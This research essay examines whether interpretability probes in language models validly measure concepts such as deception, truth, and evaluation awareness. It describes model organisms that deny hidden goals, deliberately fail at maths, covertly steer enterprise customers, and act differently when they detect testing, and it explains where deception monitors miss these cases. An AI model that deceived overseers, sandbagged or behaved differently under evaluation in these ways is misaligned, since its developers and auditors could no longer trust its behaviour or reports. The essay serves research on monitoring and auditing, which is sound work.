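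Sabotage usually leaves traces in a transcript. A more interesting test used eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so a monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart. The probe's AUC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately fails at maths. However, a much simpler method did equally well. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, and its median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

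The eighth organism steers customers towards a fictional cloud company, but only if the system prompt says they are enterprise customers. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, but flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free customers doesn't believe it has the goal, in which case the denial is sincere.

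They give a similar explanation for the maths model and have some evidence for it, since the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the model failing on purpose. But Cooney and colleagues had found that their maths models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94 percent of new maths problems, which they took as a sign that the belief was robust. Both teams could be right if the model "knows" its goal while doing maths but not while answering questions about itself. Still, if a lie the probe misses can always be redescribed as a sincere denial, no result would count against the probe. Researchers need to decide what the model believes in that exact context before they look at the probe's score.

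Other results from 2026 are more mixed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified results with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 percent of cases at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at 1 percent, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss most cases when few false positives are allowed. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it reread what Gemini had done, not from Gemini itself. Such a probe may recognise text that looks deceptive, but it can't reveal what Gemini believed.

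Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a general deception probe is the right goal. Their best single probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe in hindsight for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations first specify which deception they are worried about. The main evidence for a general probe is Hollinsworth and colleagues' broad training data, though it targets falsehoods and would not help with Mary.

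### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, used evidence from inside the model to study whether it recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers found representations related to artificial or suspicious situations and suppressed them by steering. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on those representations, although the usual doubts about steering apply.

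In 2026 Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to study Claude Mythos Preview's episodes of concealment, which Peiris wants to test with emotion probes. Such features can help researchers choose what to investigate, but finding a feature active in one worrying episode doesn't establish how often it detects concealment. To measure that, somebody would have to label many other episodes as concealment or not, which requires deciding whether leaving something out of a summary counts.

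In both cases the developer's own team picked out the internal concepts. Outside organisations, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, tested Sonnet 4.5, but they studied its behaviour. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI's risk framework uses MASK, so its definition of dishonesty comes from outside the company. But MASK evaluates a model's answers, not its activations.

Philosophers have mostly influenced this work through their publications. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's article on lying to explain why they avoid the word "deception", and von Klinski and colleagues start from a definition by the philosopher Don Fallis. In both papers, language models then did much of the labelling. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided which of the agents' steps were sabotage, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the flat-earthers' answers were false,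 before one of the researchers checked them by hand. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann ran experiments themselves. They retrained other people's probes, tested them on negated sentences, and found a fault that did not show up in the probes' accuracy scores.

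## Tests of whether a probe measures the expert's concept

Levinstein and Herrmann found the fault in the truth probes by adding "not" to sentences, a change absent from the probes' original data. Psychologists have had a theory of such checks since the 1950s. They needed one because they study things like anxiety and openness to experience, which nobody can measure directly the way one measures height.

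### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists call such a quantity a construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes its two core kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is that these measures agree with each other more than with measures of other constructs. For example, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should agree with clinicians' ratings of anxiety, and agree with them more than with ratings of tiredness.

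This evidence supports a particular reading of a score, so calling a questionnaire valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for. An English vocabulary test may measure English vocabulary well in everyone who takes it, but it would measure intelligence poorly in people who started learning English last year. The retina specialists' consensus has a similar limit because it follows one panel's rule.

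Decodability is convergent evidence at best, since it shows that the probe's score agrees with somebody's labels. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a short example to show that perfect decodability is compatible with no discriminant evidence at all. Let $T$ be the target concept and $N$ a nuisance attribute, each either 0 or 1. In a restaurant review, $T$ could be good service and $N$ good food. Compare a score that equals $T$ with one that equals $T + 0.5N$:

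| Review | $T$ | $N$ | First score: $T$ | Second score: $T + 0.5N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUC of 1. A threshold of 0.75 also classifies all four reviews correctly with either score. But rewriting only the sentence about the food changes the second score by 0.5 and leaves the first unchanged. In this example, accuracy would reveal the problem only if the food counted for at least as much as the service in the second score.

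### Equally accurate probes, different nuisances

Klein tested how often real probes behave like the second score, using two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance. For each pair and model, Klein compared 70 standard probes. Three methods, with ten versions in total, were each applied at seven layers.

In one of the four settings, the target was whether a short biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was the person's gender. Klein trained the probes on samples of 2,000 biographies in which 90 percent of the surgeons were men and 90 percent of the nurses were women, close to the 85 and 91 percent in the full collection. Another language model then rewrote test biographies, swapping only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. Two models judged each pair without knowing which text was the rewrite or what should have changed.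 Both accepted 93 percent of the 1,561 pairs.

Klein measured each probe's sensitivity to the nuisance as

$$\frac{\text{average change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average score when } T=1 \;-\; \text{average score when } T=0}$$

and counted a change as positive if it went the way the training data would suggest, e.g. towards "surgeon" when a woman became a man. If surgeons score 5 on average and nurses score 1, and the rewrite raises the score by 1.2, the sensitivity is 0.3.

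On Qwen, the best probe had an AUC of 0.998, and 65 of the 70 probes were statistically equivalent to it. Among those 65, changing the gender moved the score by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between the scores for a nurse and a surgeon. A researcher who chose a probe by AUC would have had no reason to prefer the one at 9 percent. When Klein trained the probes on samples in which gender and occupation were unrelated, the average shift almost disappeared, and the best AUC was still 0.995.

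The table gives the ranges for all four settings, again for probes as accurate as the best one and trained on data where target and nuisance went together 90 percent of the time:

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | Good food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Words like "not" and "never" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
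| Negative product review | Words like "I" and "my" | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For some of the "service" probes on Qwen, then, rewriting the food sentence caused most of the response that a real change in service would cause. These probes would still have passed a convergent test, because every highly accurate probe responded about as much as it should when the service sentence changed (0.84 to 1.19, where 1 is ideal).

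The last two rows show that the sensitivity comes from the training sample, which researchers choose, rather than from associations in the original reviews. Negation is much more common in the original negative reviews than in the positive ones (64 against 30 percent), while the first person is about equally common in both. The probes still picked up the first person at least as strongly as negation, because Klein had made the two nuisances equally predictive in the training samples.

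Even with balanced samples, the food rewrites on Qwen moved the service scores of individual reviews by a median of 25 percent of the gap, though the increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Synonym swaps moved the scores by 6 percent, but those were smaller edits. The directions for good food and good service are also close together in the activations, so a probe for one will tend to pick up some of the other.

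The study has several limits. Each setting tests one anticipated nuisance, so a probe that passes may still track another. The judges were language models that often disagreed with each other. Two other models checked a sample of the accepted edits and flagged between 12 and 22 percent of the negation edits as changing the opinion or a fact, or breaking the text. The evidence is better for the restaurant reviews, where people wrote the edits and five workers labelled each text; 94 percent of the edits that both judges accepted were also correct by the human labels. Klein tested only linear probes on two fairly small models, and measured what a score tracks in the text but not what the model computes with it.

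Klein's appendix includes a result closer to safety work. Probes for toxic comments had AUCs above 0.9 when trained on data where toxicity usually coincided with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. But the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that didn't.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) looked for nuisances without naming them first. They trained a probe for an object such as a horse on an image network, then collected 50 images without a horse that the probe had wrongly flagged. They used those 50 as the positive examples for a second probe, so its training images contained no horses. Over 148 objects, the first probes detected the object with 81 percent accuracy and the second with 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of the first probes' accuracy could therefore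 come from whatever usually surrounds the object. The two probes' vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.44 between the vectors for sinks and toilets.

Concepts that overlap in meaning are harder still. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.943 between the vectors for warmth (versus coldness) and empathy (versus indifference) in Qwen3-8B. It also splits each concept's stories in half and builds a vector from each half. The difference between neighbouring concepts was more than twice the noise, so the two directions are distinct. But anything that moves the activation one unit along the warmth vector also raises the empathy score by 0.94. To interpret a high score as empathy, an auditor would need texts that are warm but not empathetic.

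### Random labels and random networks

Control tasks address the worry that a probe is flexible enough to fit any labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in 2019. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label, train the same kind of probe on these labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task to get the probe's selectivity. A probe that gets 97 percent on parts of speech and 93 percent on random labels has a selectivity of only 4 points.

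Concept vectors made by subtracting averages need a different version of the control, because they aren't trained on the data they classify. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built such a control for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël followed a published recipe but randomly swapped the labels that gave the vector its meaning. In eight comparisons, the vectors made with swapped labels scored 70 to 116 percent as high as the published ones.

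This is partly because the recipe reports only the best layer's score and ignores the sign, so even a random vector has many chances to do well. Another reason is that the test items were easy to tell apart by their wording, since the "testing" ones were multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" ones were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUC of 0.993.

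A random network tests whether the concept owes anything to what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The paper proposes running the whole probing procedure on copies of the network with random weights. If $B$ is the number of random copies, the p-value is

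$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, of which four match the real network, $p$ is 5/101, or about 0.05.

In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they never significantly beat probes on random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only in the middle layers. A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model called Pythia. Probes on its last layers clearly beat probes on random copies, but much of the geographic information was already in the fixed list of numbers that the model starts from for each word.

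A network may have the concept even if its probe fails this test. The word "dreadful" indicates a reviewer's opinion before any layer has processed it, and random layers presumably preserve enough information about the word for a probe to detect it. In that case, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the network computed the sentiment. The structural probe study used a random layer for the same purpose, and the protein study used shuffled weights. The trained network did much better in both.

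Neither control would detect the problem with Klein's surgeon probe, which mixes gender with occupation. The activations encode gender, and a trained network probably represents it better than a random one does, so the probe should pass both controls easily.

### New examples and new wording

If a probe has found a concept, a second set of examples of that concept should lead to roughly the same direction. With TCAV, the method from the retina study, even the choice of random comparison images affects the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that using ten times as many comparison images reduces the vector's variance to roughly a tenth. The TCAV score can still be unstable, because an image with sensitivity near zero can count as positive or negative. Yan and colleagues address a similar problem in naming neurons by resampling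 the test images many times and reporting a set of possible names instead of a single one.

Using more images only reduces the effect of which images happened to be sampled, and doesn't show whether someone else's examples of the concept would give the same result. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using seven sets of questions on subjects from trivia to biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and a probe trained on one set usually did much worse on another, except when the sets were similar, such as two collections of general-knowledge questions. Training a probe on six sets together and testing it on the seventh didn't solve the problem.

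One explanation is that the model represents correctness along several dimensions, and each dataset reveals a few of them. Another is that the model's representations of being right about a date and being right about a sum have little in common. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either way it would be misleading to call a probe trained on trivia a truth detector.

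To get a vector for evaluation awareness, researchers take the average activation for prompts that announce a test and subtract the average for prompts that look like ordinary use. In the main experiment, Noël wrote six wordings of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 pairs, with identical tasks inside them. Vectors from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Vectors from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

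This was enough to reverse the conclusion about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, 21 of Noël's combinations gave a positive correlation between size and score, and 15 gave a negative one. Both published results fell within the range of these correlations. Two other series of models also produced correlations of both signs.

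Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which psychologists use to work out how much of a score comes from the person and how much from the choice of questions or examiners. With $k$ prompt combinations and $n$ sets of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{wording}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

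Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance that comes from real differences between models, $V_{\text{wording}}$ is how much those differences depend on the wording, $V_{\text{items}}$ is how much they depend on the items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains. A perfectly reliable comparison scores 1. With one combination, which is the usual practice, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These figures come from only four models and varied a lot between series, so the exact values are much less certain than the finding that wording matters more than items.

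### Interventions

A probe can pass all of these tests even if the model never uses what the probe reads. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested the effect of removing directions linked to capitulation, in which a model flips its answer, from the activations. Removing a direction that scored 0.632, significantly better than shuffled labels would, changed nothing, and neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing a third, which scored 0.778, cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points. Weak probes may therefore explain some of the cases where steering fails, but three models are too few to establish a general threshold, and the paper doesn't propose one.

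A failed intervention can also be the researcher's fault, because the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the examples vary within each group. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction gives little weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. When $\lambda$ is very large, it is simply the difference between the averages.

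Suppose a layer produces two numbers, both of which are 1 higher on average in true sentences, but the second has nine times the variance within each group. With $\lambda = 0$ the weights are 1 and 1/9, which makes a good probe because the noisier number counts for little. But making the model treat a false sentence as true probably requires raising both numbers equally. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference than the best direction for probing was. An auditor who steers with a probe's own weights and sees no effect should therefore try the simple difference before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

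A successful intervention also needs checking. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to judge factual statements incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features the probe relied on most and, separately, the features the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared on both lists. Removing shared features changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, against 6 percent for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random ones. The gap was narrower (12.2 against 8.5 percent) on statements the researchers hadn't used to make the lists.

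In one test with 800 statements, removing shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". So these features influence the model, but they seem to push it towards saying "True" whether or not that is correct. An expert on truth or lying would want to know this before anyone names the features.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) would require causal control for any claim about a model's mechanisms. That seems right for such claims, but it is too strict for a monitor, which can warn correctly by reading information that the model contains but doesn't use.

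### Whether the labels express the concept

Every test so far takes the labels as given. The earlier rule marks a passage as fearful if it mentions being afraid or terrified. A probe trained on those labels would probably be more accurate than one trained on random labels or on a network with random weights. A second set of passages, labelled by the same rule, would give nearly the same direction. Steering the model along that direction might well make it write about terrified people. An emotion researcher could still say that the probe has found only the vocabulary of fear, and none of these results would show that she was wrong.

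*Use and usability* (2026) makes a related point about both brains and networks. Scientists who disagree about a system's task will decode different things from it, and decoding cannot settle which task is the right one to ask about.

Deciding whether a probe measures the expert's concept takes people who can judge both the labels and the method. The emotion researcher may not know that a vector also depends on which other emotions were on the list, and the engineer, who does know, may accept a rule that any emotion researcher would find absurd. Even Klein's test depends on such judgement, because someone has to think of the nuisance and decide whether an edit changed anything else. One kind of accepted edit replaced "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary", which is supposed to add a negation and leave the opinion equally strong. A careful reader would say that it weakens the praise.

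A reasonable procedure would be to collect cases where the probe and the labels disagree, or where rival definitions of the concept give different answers. Several experts would label these cases without seeing the probe's scores. Someone with at least interactional expertise in both the domain and machine learning would then work out whether each discrepancy comes from the labels, the probe or the definition. A few hundred cases would probably be enough to find the common problems, and the experts wouldn't spend time on the thousands that everyone agrees on.

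### What an audit report should state

If a developer says that a probe found no sign of deception in its new model, an auditor would need the items listed below to interpret that claim. The list is inferred from the six cases and the tests above, and is not an existing standard.

1. *The source of the definition.* The report should name the text, formula, person or model that supplied it, and the version of the dataset. The German role labels kept traces of an older theory that their name didn't mention.
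2. *Rival definitions.* It should say which other definitions experts use and whether the result changes under them. A detector of knowing falsehoods can be excellent and still miss every misleading truth.
3. *Who labelled, and how far they agreed.* This includes language models that did the labelling. Agreement should come with the hard cases shown separately, since two people who follow the same incomplete rule will agree.
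4. *Named nuisances.* For each one, the report should give the probe's sensitivity to edits that change only the nuisance, and its accuracy where nuisance and target disagree. It should also give the scores for random labels, random networks and every wording that the team tried.
5. *Causal evidence.* It should describe the intervention, the comparison with random directions and the data, or say that there was no intervention.
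6. *Error rates in the setting of use.* These should be at the threshold that the monitor will actually use, with an estimate of how rare the behaviour is, since that affects what share of the alarms will be false.

Published recommendations already cover much of the second half of the list. Klein asks researchers to name plausible nuisances and test for them, Noël wants the score for every prompt, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for comparisons with random networks, a measure of uncertainty and a statement of the claim's scope. It points out that many of these checks need little computation. The first three items would take more work because they require people outside the machine learning team.

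### Useful detectors without valid concepts

A safety team might object that only the sixth item matters, because the team needs an alarm for deception, not a theory of it. A smoke detector saves lives by responding to particles in the air, though it has no concept of fire, and people tolerate false alarms from burnt toast.

The objection has some merit. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts. They say these labels don't show whether the model knows a fact. But steering along the direction made the models say "I don't know" 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts. The increase was only 2 to 5 points where a model kept giving the same wrong answer. A developer could use both findings without settling what it means for a model to know something.

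A deception probe's error rates also depend on the definition of deception, because somebody has to decide which responses count as errors. Everybody can agree afterwards whether a smoke detector missed a fire, but a probe misses a case when it fails to flag a response that was labelled deceptive. If the labels are bad, the team will get the wrong error rate, however precisely they measure it.

A probe's error rate also holds only for data similar to the test data. Klein's most accurate service probes on Qwen had AUCs of about 0.96. On reviews that praised the food and criticized the service, or the reverse, their AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.69, the lowest of which is worse than guessing. Anyone using a probe as a safety monitor has to expect such a change, because a new model or a new kind of user can break a correlation that held throughout the tests.

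The objection is most convincing when the outcome can be checked without an expert. For example, if a probe predicts whether code will fail hidden tests, the team can run the tests and keep measuring the probe's errors as new code comes in. The team can then cover the first three items in a sentence or two of its report, as long as it describes the probe as a predictor of failed tests and not as a detector of dishonesty.
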